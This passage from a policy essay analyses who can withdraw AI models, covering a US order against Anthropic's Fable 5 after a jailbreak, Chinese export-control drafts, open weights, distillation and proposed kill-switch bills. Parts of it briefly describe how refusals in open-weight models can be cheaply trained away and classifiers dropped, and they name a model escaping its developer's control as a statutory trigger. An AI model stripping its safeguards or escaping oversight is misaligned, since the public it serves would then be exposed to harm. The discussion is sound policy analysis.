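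If a data centre in Norway orders chips so that it can rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer for training its own model, the exporter now needs a licence. The rule does not apply when a bank in Frankfurt sends questions to an American model in Virginia, because the bank is not Chinese and the chips have not left the United States. Even a Chinese customer's occasional questions would use only a tiny fraction of the computing power set as the rule's threshold. A foreign data centre that ran a model mostly for one very large Chinese customer might come closer to that threshold, but the licence would still be for the chips.

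BIS cautiously attached the licence to the shipment of chips because it was unsure whether it could regulate remote use directly. It was bolder about data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they will "face future export restrictions". BIS is again using the threat of later restrictions to change what companies do now. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about existing data centres open to challenge.

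The same rule removed entry 4E091, the 2025 control on model weights, from the control list. BIS had not enforced the entry since May 2025, so little changed in practice. But the government gave up its only published standard for restricting a model, and it can still restrict one by private letter. Chip exporters, by contrast, now have a numerical threshold and deadlines, and they can comment until 19 January.

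BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also led the first response to the Fable 5 jailbreak. A developer that wants to know whether it will receive the next letter may therefore learn more from the White House and the Treasury than from BIS, which would send it.

Chip policy was still unsettled in December. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and strictly enforcing the controls on chips and computing power. They think a middle path is more likely. If Washington bargains, it could grant chip licences as concessions to Beijing, as it did in 2025. Developers waiting to release a model have no comparable public debate to follow, and the task force has until February to decide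 what it wants from them.

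## China's draft controls and the limits set by open-weight models

China proposed a standard for restricting AI models a month before BIS removed its only published one. On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft addition to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power (商务部, 2026). The ministries revise the catalogue from time to time. In July 2025, they dropped some traditional Chinese building techniques and added methods of making battery materials and extracting gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

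The draft also matters to people who worry about an American kill switch, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A customer who wants a model that the US government cannot withdraw will often have to download one from a Chinese developer, and China has begun to regulate what those developers may send abroad.

### What the Chinese draft covers

The ministries would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence whatever their size. For other models, Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out three tests. A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model meets any one of them:

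- Training it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure that BIS used in 2025.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The size test catches models that the first test would miss. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them on each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. The training takes

6 × (5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>

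operations, about an eighth of the limit, but the developer would still need a licence. The ranking test is harder to plan for. A company can count operations and parameters before it starts training, but its model's rank depends on what rivals release in the meantime.

The ministries also set numerical tests for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. One test is the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once. The ministries would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence for AI-assisted searches for software flaws.

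The controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong applies this exemption to the leading Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but anyone may keep using the open versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, is exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the size limit, but it is not exempt because Baidu has kept its weights closed.

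A developer that wants to publish a restricted model for the first time would need a licence, but an automatic one. In answers carried by CCTV News (央视新闻), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company had filed. A Chinese company running a restricted model in its own cloud abroad would also need only an automatic licence, but installing one on a foreign customer's servers would normally require an ordinary licence. Baidu could therefore publish ERNIE 5.0's weights more easily than it could supply them to a single foreign bank.

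The draft controls do not cover hosted access. The spokesperson listed APIs, apps, websites and online software services as excluded, along with small versions of a model that run on a user's own device. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the same distinction between deploying a model abroad and letting foreigners use it through an API.

### Registration and its first users

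The ministries took comments on the list until 15 November, but a registration duty began on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology, even if the export was already under way. They have to state the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the approximate price. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry may add other cases "by notice", a power somewhat like the American is-informed letter, except that so far the ministry can only demand a filing.

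The rule on foreign control reflects a recent case. Manus, a company that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was off. Rong sees the affair as an important reason for the new controls. Without a rule on foreign control, a foreign buyer could easily avoid the licence requirement for sending files abroad by acquiring the company that held them.

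DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a story from The Next Web, reports that neither company immediately replied to requests for comment and that The Next Web had not independently verified the post. The English headline also goes further than the Chinese post, which says that the two companies registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. "Cleared" suggests that officials made a decision, but the announcement describes only a filing and gives no grounds for refusing one.

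### How the draft differs from the June order

The Chinese draft would mainly stop companies from handing models over, whereas Lutnick's order stopped people from using two models. A bank in Frankfurt could still send questions to ERNIE 5.0 in China, as it could have with American models under the 2025 US rule. The licence requirement would apply only if the bank wanted its own copy. The draft's scope is therefore roughly the same as that of the 2025 BIS rule, which Commerce went beyond in June.

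On paper, both governments treat all foreign countries alike. The ministry's spokesperson said the revision was not aimed at any country. But the Chinese controls apply when technology leaves China, and none of the listed cases for registration mentions foreign staff working there, whereas Lutnick's order applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

The Chinese approach favours a group of countries that Beijing helped to assemble, so Yuyuan Tantian flatters it by contrasting it with American plans that sort countries by their loyalties. The ministry promises extra "convenience and support" for certain exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the organization has its headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. The preference concerns training, shared technology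 and common rules, so it is much narrower than the 2025 American list of 18 partners.

Chinese developers got more notice than Anthropic, which had no published criteria to go by and immediately lost the right to serve foreigners. They could read numerical limits and had 30 days to comment. Lawyers who took part in earlier discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had adjusted some entries after hearing from companies. But registration began without a grace period, and outsiders knew little about the plans beforehand. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks from June onwards, with options that ranged from light registration to keeping the strongest future models inside China.

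The ministries chose a relatively light control. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so. The automatic licence supports this reading. Once every new release of a restricted model passes through the ministry, officials could keep the next one in China by making approval more discretionary. This would not let them recall models already released, such as Kimi K3.

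### What a downloaded copy is worth

Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so a user whose model is switched off loses at most its advantage over the best available substitute. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap was smaller or absent for particular jobs. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in July Kimi K3 beat every rival in blind tests of frontend coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see), and that Moonshot published its full weights on 27 July. A web designer who lost Fable 5 that week could have switched to Kimi K3 with little loss, but a bank that used Mythos 5 to search its own systems for flaws could not have counted on finding an equal.

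The gap also closes with time. Suppose that the best open model is 12 per cent less useful to a customer than the withdrawn one, and that open models take six months to catch up with it at a steady pace. The loss falls from 12 per cent to nothing and averages 6 per cent, so an order that never ended would cost the customer the equivalent of

0.06 × 182 days ≈ 11 days

without the model. The first 18 days would account for about two of them.

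The calculation assumes that the government withdraws one model and leaves its successors alone. If officials withheld every new American model, open models would match the first one after six months, but Americans would by then be using something better. Foreign customers would stay 12 per cent behind for as long as the policy lasted. A government that wants lasting leverage therefore has to keep restricting new models, and each restriction gives foreign customers a stronger reason to invest in substitutes.

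The same gap limits what an order can keep from an attacker. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could find every flaw that Fable 5 found in Amazon's research, so the order did nothing to stop a hacker who had that model. It may have achieved more if it kept someone from using the full abilities of Mythos 5. Just Security argues that, in the wider contest between the United States and China, export controls can gain time but cannot decide who leads in AI once open weights have spread. A few months can help if defenders use them to repair their systems.

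### Whether controls need something physical

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number, check the building that houses it and visit later to see who is using it. A company that sells hosted access knows little more than a customer's email address, IP address and answers on a registration form. Cheap software can disguise the customer's location, and an American can pass a model's answers on to a foreigner.

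This explains why Anthropic could not quickly exclude foreigners alone, but it does not show that export controls fail on hosted models. Users lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived because every request went through servers that ran the model with Anthropic's consent. Those servers let Anthropic cut everyone off, but they were poorly suited to distinguishing foreign users from Americans. R Street's argument fits open weights much better, since a person who runs a downloaded model needs no account with its developer.

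Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is just before publication, when only the developer has the weights. China's draft applies its automatic licence at that point. BIS could try to do the same by sending a letter to an American developer that was about to publish, but it would then face the free speech arguments from the encryption cases in their strongest form. After publication, a government has to look for chokepoints in what people need to run the model.

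### Chips, hosts and updates

They need a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes

2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 chips

and answering questions takes more memory on top. A large hospital might buy that many chips, but a small company would normally rent them. Chips are exactly the kind of object that R Street's inspectors can count. An exporting government could refuse to sell them, although it would find it much harder to take back chips that a customer already owned.

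Chip controls are better at limiting how many people a model can serve than at stopping its use. The November rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies applies from roughly 760 H100s. A data centre below that threshold could hold 30 copies of the model's weights. To stop one organisation from running one copy, officials would need a far lower threshold, and they would then have to license a great deal of ordinary computing.

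Cloud companies are an easier target. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". The Entity List would hinder Moonshot's purchases of American technology but would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that others already have. Liability for hosts would affect users much more. A start-up that rents chips from an American cloud company could lose an open model almost as suddenly as it lost Fable 5, and a foreign company using the same cloud could lose it too. A firm in Frankfurt that owned its hardware could keep running the model.

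Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations wrote to warn against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both have money at stake. Their customers would also lose out under such restrictions. A customer who chose an open model to avoid depending on one government may still depend on that government for the hardware that runs it.

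A downloaded model keeps working, but its owner still depends on the developer for new releases to keep up. Gradient Flow advises companies to keep a backup provider and to stop assuming that Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek will release every future model worldwide at once with downloadable weights. Chinese laboratories seemed less worried. Their leaders told Asia Society at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Asia Society thought the consensus in favour of open weights might be less durable than the leaders believed.

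Beijing supports open weights partly as a hedge against American bans on exporting computing power, according to the Jamestown Foundation. That reason to keep releasing them could weaken if China made enough good chips at home, or if its best models became much better than anybody else's. If Beijing withheld next year's model, customers would have time to look for another supplier, whereas the American order in June took away a model that people were using that evening.

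### What open release costs in safety

Publishing a model's weights protects customers from a kill switch, but it also protects criminals. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone running the model could have left out its classifiers. A developer can also train a model to refuse requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken or remove the refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies. This takes only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, and they can do it in private.

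Open release also prevents a developer from seeing how people use its model. Anthropic could report a Chinese state hacking campaign in November 2025 because the hackers were using its hosted service, where it could also close their accounts. When hackers run an open model on their own machines, its developer has no record of what they do. If the model is found after release to help people cause serious harm, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people who most want the old one will keep it.

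Yuyuan Tantian makes the best case for open weights. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so open weights let universities, small companies and governments check a developer's claims for themselves. They can also build safety tools more cheaply. Independent checks would have been useful in June, when almost all the public evidence about Fable 5 came from Anthropic. But testers who find a danger in a published model can only warn people about it.

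Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 made the question more pressing. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed a company to publish such a capable model. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, but the concern about open release does not depend on that rivalry. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, abilities that Anthropic limited to fewer than 200 vetted organisations in June would be available to anyone around the end of the year.

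The Chinese draft does little to control the spread of open-weight models, even though the ministry gives the uncontrolled spread of dangerous technology as one of its reasons for acting. It exempts everything already published and makes a new open release easier than a private sale. The planned ban on exporting technology for generating malicious code might cover a specialised hacking tool, but it is less clear how officials would apply it to a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code.

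### Distillation

A foreign developer can also acquire some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. A licence for exporting weights does not stop distillation, because no weights leave the provider's servers. If the developer then publishes the weights of its own model, a letter from the US government cannot withdraw that model.

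Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. A Chinese reply to earlier accusations, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, claims that many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models. It adds that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to open Chinese models.

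Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in promoting its own account. I think the second account is more likely, because developers that can train models with trillions of parameters have considerable skill of their own.

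How much a licence for hosted access could achieve depends on how much of open models' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, selling access steadily reduces the value of being able to switch a model off, and cutting off the companies responsible would slow the next open models. If only a little does, cutting them off would barely delay those models. In either case, a government would do better to have providers look for accounts that ask questions on an industrial scale than to withdraw a model from everyone. The June order stopped new questions for 18 days, but a developer that had already saved Fable 5's answers could go on training with them.

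## Who should be able to withdraw a model

Since June, people have argued about who besides the developer should be able to withdraw a hosted model. Hardly anyone would leave the decision entirely to developers. Anthropic, itself a developer, writes that AI "should not be governed by the industry alone".

### Officials acting by letter

Lutnick's order had some support in Congress. In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking abilities as a national security issue. He added that the response should not disadvantage allies or the people who defend critical infrastructure, which the June order did.

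Officials who can act by letter can respond on the day they learn of a danger, even if the evidence is intelligence they cannot publish. Congress doesn't have to predict the danger. But an official with a bad reason can act just as easily. The Cato Institute essay judges the order by four principles: people should know the rules, they should have time to adapt, officials should stay within their legal powers, and like cases should get like treatment. Anthropic had no published rule and no time to adapt.

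It is harder to say what treating companies equally requires. A food safety agency can fairly recall only one company's spinach if the same limit on bacteria applies to every grower. An order against one AI company could be fair in the same way, but Lutnick's letter stated no limit that applied to other companies.

R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes two critics, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who also disagree with Anthropic's approach to regulation. They argue that unexplained orders will make companies hold back new models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, but calls the June order "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it came after the model's release and followed no agreed threshold.

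### Retaliation and the supply-chain designation

The fear that officials might use such a power to punish a company comes largely from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American company.

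The Pentagon said it was concerned about sabotage and theft of data, which is hard to believe given an email described in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On 4 March, hours before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation, Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal and asked him to change a prepositional phrase. Michael is the Pentagon official who in October endorsed export controls as a way to keep AI developers in line. A memo by Amodei leaked to the press 17 minutes after the email, which may explain why the talks collapsed but does not support the stated concern about sabotage.

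The administration was inconsistent afterwards too. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were giving more agencies access to Mythos.

Two courts then disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in Northern California found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

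Judge Rita Lin had granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in California much earlier, on 26 March, about three weeks after the designation. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company in breach of the First Amendment (*Anthropic vs DoW 6*). That was quick for a court, but the June order lasted only 18 days, so a company facing a similar order cannot rely on getting an injunction in time. Its position would be even weaker in an export case, because export law excludes most ordinary court review.

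None of this proves that Lutnick sent the June letter as a punishment. Amazon's report was real, and he lifted the order once Anthropic had made changes. But Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Senator Angus King told CyberScoop that the administration's open dislike of the company made him a little sceptical. Because the letter gave no reasons, King had to judge it by the people who sent it.

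### An agency under a statute

On 10 June, two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive had asked Congress to give the government power over models like his company's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass safety tests. He proposed that outside experts test the models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over an AI system, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the accompanying proposal, adds fines that would be linked to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

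An agency of this kind could publish its rules before a dispute with any particular company arose, and could employ people who know how to test models. But the comparison with aviation makes it look somewhat more capable than it would be, because engineers know how much stress a wing can bear, whereas in June specialists could not agree on how serious one jailbreak was. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. He would let authorised private organisations do the testing and have the government inspect them.

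The bill closest to his essay is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Unlike a ban on foreign customers, this power could stop a model that its developer is still testing, because it would cover development and internal use as well as release.

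A second bill, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would first consult the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would also require large developers to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

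Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their September bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). When Congress bans a whole category, an official has less room to single out a company he dislikes. But Congress has to define the category correctly, and the objection in Reason's title is that this ban would cover models people already use.

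In October 2025, long before the June order, David Sacks raised a different objection to Anthropic's approach. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. The same worry applies to federal licensing, because a large company can easily afford testers and lawyers and a start-up may not be able to.

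The bills partly address this with thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only from companies with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Ongoing assessment by a licensed evaluator would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that had spent $200 million would face neither requirement, although the Secretary could still suspend its model if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sacks's objection is stronger for a company that has just passed $1 billion in spending and competes with much larger ones. But the informal system he defended in June also favours large companies, because few start-ups could keep engineers in Washington for two weeks to answer officials' questions, as OpenAI could.

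The more serious weakness of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that a political appointee would still make the decision. Representative Bennie Thompson complained in June that political appointees were deciding instead of experts. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security and write down the facts and reasons for the decision, but could overrule the Under Secretary.

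### A court on the government's application

By October Anthropic wanted a judge to decide whether a model should be blocked. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

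Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. This is the best protection against retaliation in any of the proposals, because the judge has no quarrel with the company and does not work for the official who does. Anthropic had good reason to want this protection after the supply-chain designation.

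Safety advocates were still angry. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft probably made it harder to block a model than under existing law, because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. He also objected that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. This objection is weaker than his first, because the judge would already have considered that harm when deciding whether there was an imminent risk of catastrophe.

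The leaked October draft is also weaker than Anthropic's own June proposal, which called for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. In June Anthropic also said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's framework. The draft would override several state laws and never allow Commerce to set a standard for a safe model. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that it will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

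Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. That describes the draft fairly, although both worries are reasonable. The draft's biggest practical problem is delay, because a dangerous model could stay online while lawyers prepared the petition and the judge studied the evidence, unless the judge granted a temporary order first.

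### The developer alone

Anthropic had already made one major decision by itself when it announced in April that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, to the general public. Forrest, a lawyer at Paul, Weiss, describes this as a first and a wake-up call for many people in government. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to the organisations in Project Glasswing.

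No American law required Anthropic to hold the model back, so Glasswing is good evidence for leaving the decision to developers. They know their models best, can restrict one within minutes, and can refuse business that the law allows. In a 2025 statement, Amodei wrote of "products we will not build and risks we will not take", even for profit.

Project Glasswing also shows what is wrong with private control. Anthropic chose which banks and software companies could search for their own flaws with the best tool available. A hospital it left out had no right to a hearing, and its patients had no vote. The contract dispute with the Pentagon raised the same problem on a larger scale. Many people would support Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but legislatures normally set such limits, and here they depended on whether Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree on a contract.

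A careful company also cannot make its competitors careful. Security Boulevard's *AI governance by terms of service is not governance at all* (2026) argues that voluntary standards lead to a race to the bottom because companies with fewer restrictions win customers. A developer judging its own product has a conflict of interest too. In June Anthropic had to decide whether a flaw justified withdrawing the model it had just begun to sell. Public evidence suggests that it judged the flaw correctly, but a company might misjudge the next one.

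In his essay, Amodei writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that both need checks. For companies, he suggests structures like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. A trust may restrain a company's executives, but outsiders cannot appeal against its decisions.

### A body shared with allies

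The best argument for giving allied governments a say in withdrawing a model, instead of only Americans, is that these governments represent many of the people who lose access. They can also contribute evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 before the release, so its staff could have helped officials compare Amazon's finding with it.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate safety rules and share chips and the benefits of AI. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the American government could still withdraw an American model without asking anyone. Sergey Lagodinsky suggested a consortium for Europe and the middle powers whose members would share authority, but only over a model they had built together.

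A joint decision would be slow, especially if one government had secret evidence it would not share. The United States also has little reason to give up a power it already holds. Reuters reported in July, according to Politico, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. A promise to consult allies would have answered the complaint more directly, and Washington could make it without giving anyone a veto.

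### Seven questions for a statute

Whoever holds the power, a law has to settle seven questions:

1. What has to happen first? The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both use 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lieu and Moran list conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Their numbers are lower, but that trigger concerns harm a model has already done.
2. How sure does the decision-maker have to be? Under the FRONTIER Act, a preliminary determination is enough for a temporary order, and a longer one needs a written finding. Anthropic's draft requires a judge to be persuaded.
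3. What notice does the developer get? The FRONTIER Act gives it notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argues that due process also requires the government to define clearly when developers gain a legal interest in their models. A company has more to lose from an order after release than before it.
4. How much can an order cover? The FRONTIER Act allows orders limited to certain people, uses or channels of access. An order can also apply only while a particular safeguard is missing.
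5. How long does it last? Under the FRONTIER Act a temporary order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a fresh finding, but nothing in the summary limits the number of renewals.
6. Who can appeal, and to whom? The FRONTIER Act lets the developer ask for a fast hearing inside the department, where the Secretary has to justify the order. After that, only the federal courts in Washington can review it. Anthropic would have had to argue its case there, where it lost in September, and could not have gone to California, where it won in August. The summary gives no hearing to customers such as Legion.
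7. Do allies have a say? Congress would receive every order under the FRONTIER Act, but the summary mentions no foreign government.

### June 2026 under three designs

The facts of June would have led to different results under Lutnick's letter, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. This comparison assumes that Fable 5 took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is the FRONTIER Act's threshold for covering a model.

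| | Lutnick's letter | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on the night of 12 June | Off for everyone | Probably off or restricted | Probably on |
| Mythos 5 that night | Off for everyone | Probably on for most partners | On |
| What Anthropic learns | No reasons | The basis for the order and how to end it | The government's case in court |
| Last day without a new decision | None | 27 July | No ban until a judge orders one |

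Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could still have acted on Friday evening. He could have based a preliminary determination on officials' belief that the technique might unlock Mythos's hacking abilities, but he would have had to describe the danger and any repair that would remove it. Anthropic would have known that night whether a new classifier was enough. Instead, the two sides were still at an impasse the following Tuesday.

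The 45-day limit would not have helped, because the real order lasted only 18 days, but the hearing might have. The bill counts help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic could have shown there that three weaker models found the same flaws. Lutnick would then have needed evidence that the technique also unlocked something more dangerous.

He would have found it harder to justify restricting Mythos 5, whose partners did not need a jailbreak. If officials suspected that one South Korean company had links to China, an order could have named only that company.

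Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have gone to a judge that weekend with Amazon's report and any evidence the NSA had. On the public evidence, Commerce would probably have lost, and customers would have kept both models throughout. If the NSA had found a way to access Mythos's full abilities, attackers could have used Fable 5 until the judge ruled. The draft therefore gives the best result if Anthropic was right about the bypass and the worst if the officials were right.

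Either bill might also still allow officials to restrict a model through export controls. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited a different risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence, so he could argue that the Act did not affect such a letter. As Stanciuc describes it, Anthropic's draft bars "any other agency or official" from suspending a model. Since BIS is part of Commerce, the final text would have to state clearly that Commerce cannot use its export powers to avoid the court.

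### Acting too slowly and acting wrongly

Some invented numbers help to compare the two kinds of mistake. Suppose that each day without a model costs its users and developer 5 units of money. If a flaw is as bad as officials fear, each day with the model online does 100 units of damage on average. If *p* is the chance that the flaw is that bad, withdrawing the model pays when

100 × *p* > 5

or when *p* is more than one in twenty. Officials who sensibly act on a chance only just above that will be wrong about 19 times in 20. A good law therefore has to expect mistaken orders and end them quickly.

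Suppose also that experts need five days to find out how bad the flaw is. The government could leave the model online until a court has heard the results, withdraw it only for those five days, or withdraw it for 18 days whatever the tests show. If the tests confirm the danger, the model stays off under all three options, so the table omits that cost.

| Chance that the flaw is serious | Court first | Five-day order | Eighteen-day order |
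|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 100 | 25 | 77 |
| 1 in 50 | 10 | 25 | 89 |

The five-day order has a lower expected loss than going to court first only when the danger is likely enough. The longer order always has a higher expected loss than the short one, because it starts no sooner and can keep a harmless model offline for another 13 days. The need for speed therefore justifies starting a ban quickly, but not leaving it open-ended. *Freedman* similarly allowed a brief restraint on films while a judge decided.

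The result depends heavily on the damage. If a flaw could help someone release a dangerous virus, the damage might be 1,000 units a day instead of 100, and withdrawing the model would be worthwhile at a chance of one in 200. If public models already give attackers the same help, as Anthropic says they did in June, withdrawing one model prevents hardly any damage and is not worthwhile even for a day.

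An official who wants to punish a company can also claim that *p* is high, so a judge, a licensed evaluator or an allied institute has to check the estimate independently. Whoever does this would need access to the model and an agreed test before the emergency begins. If testing took three months, a 45-day order would expire before anyone knew whether the official was right.
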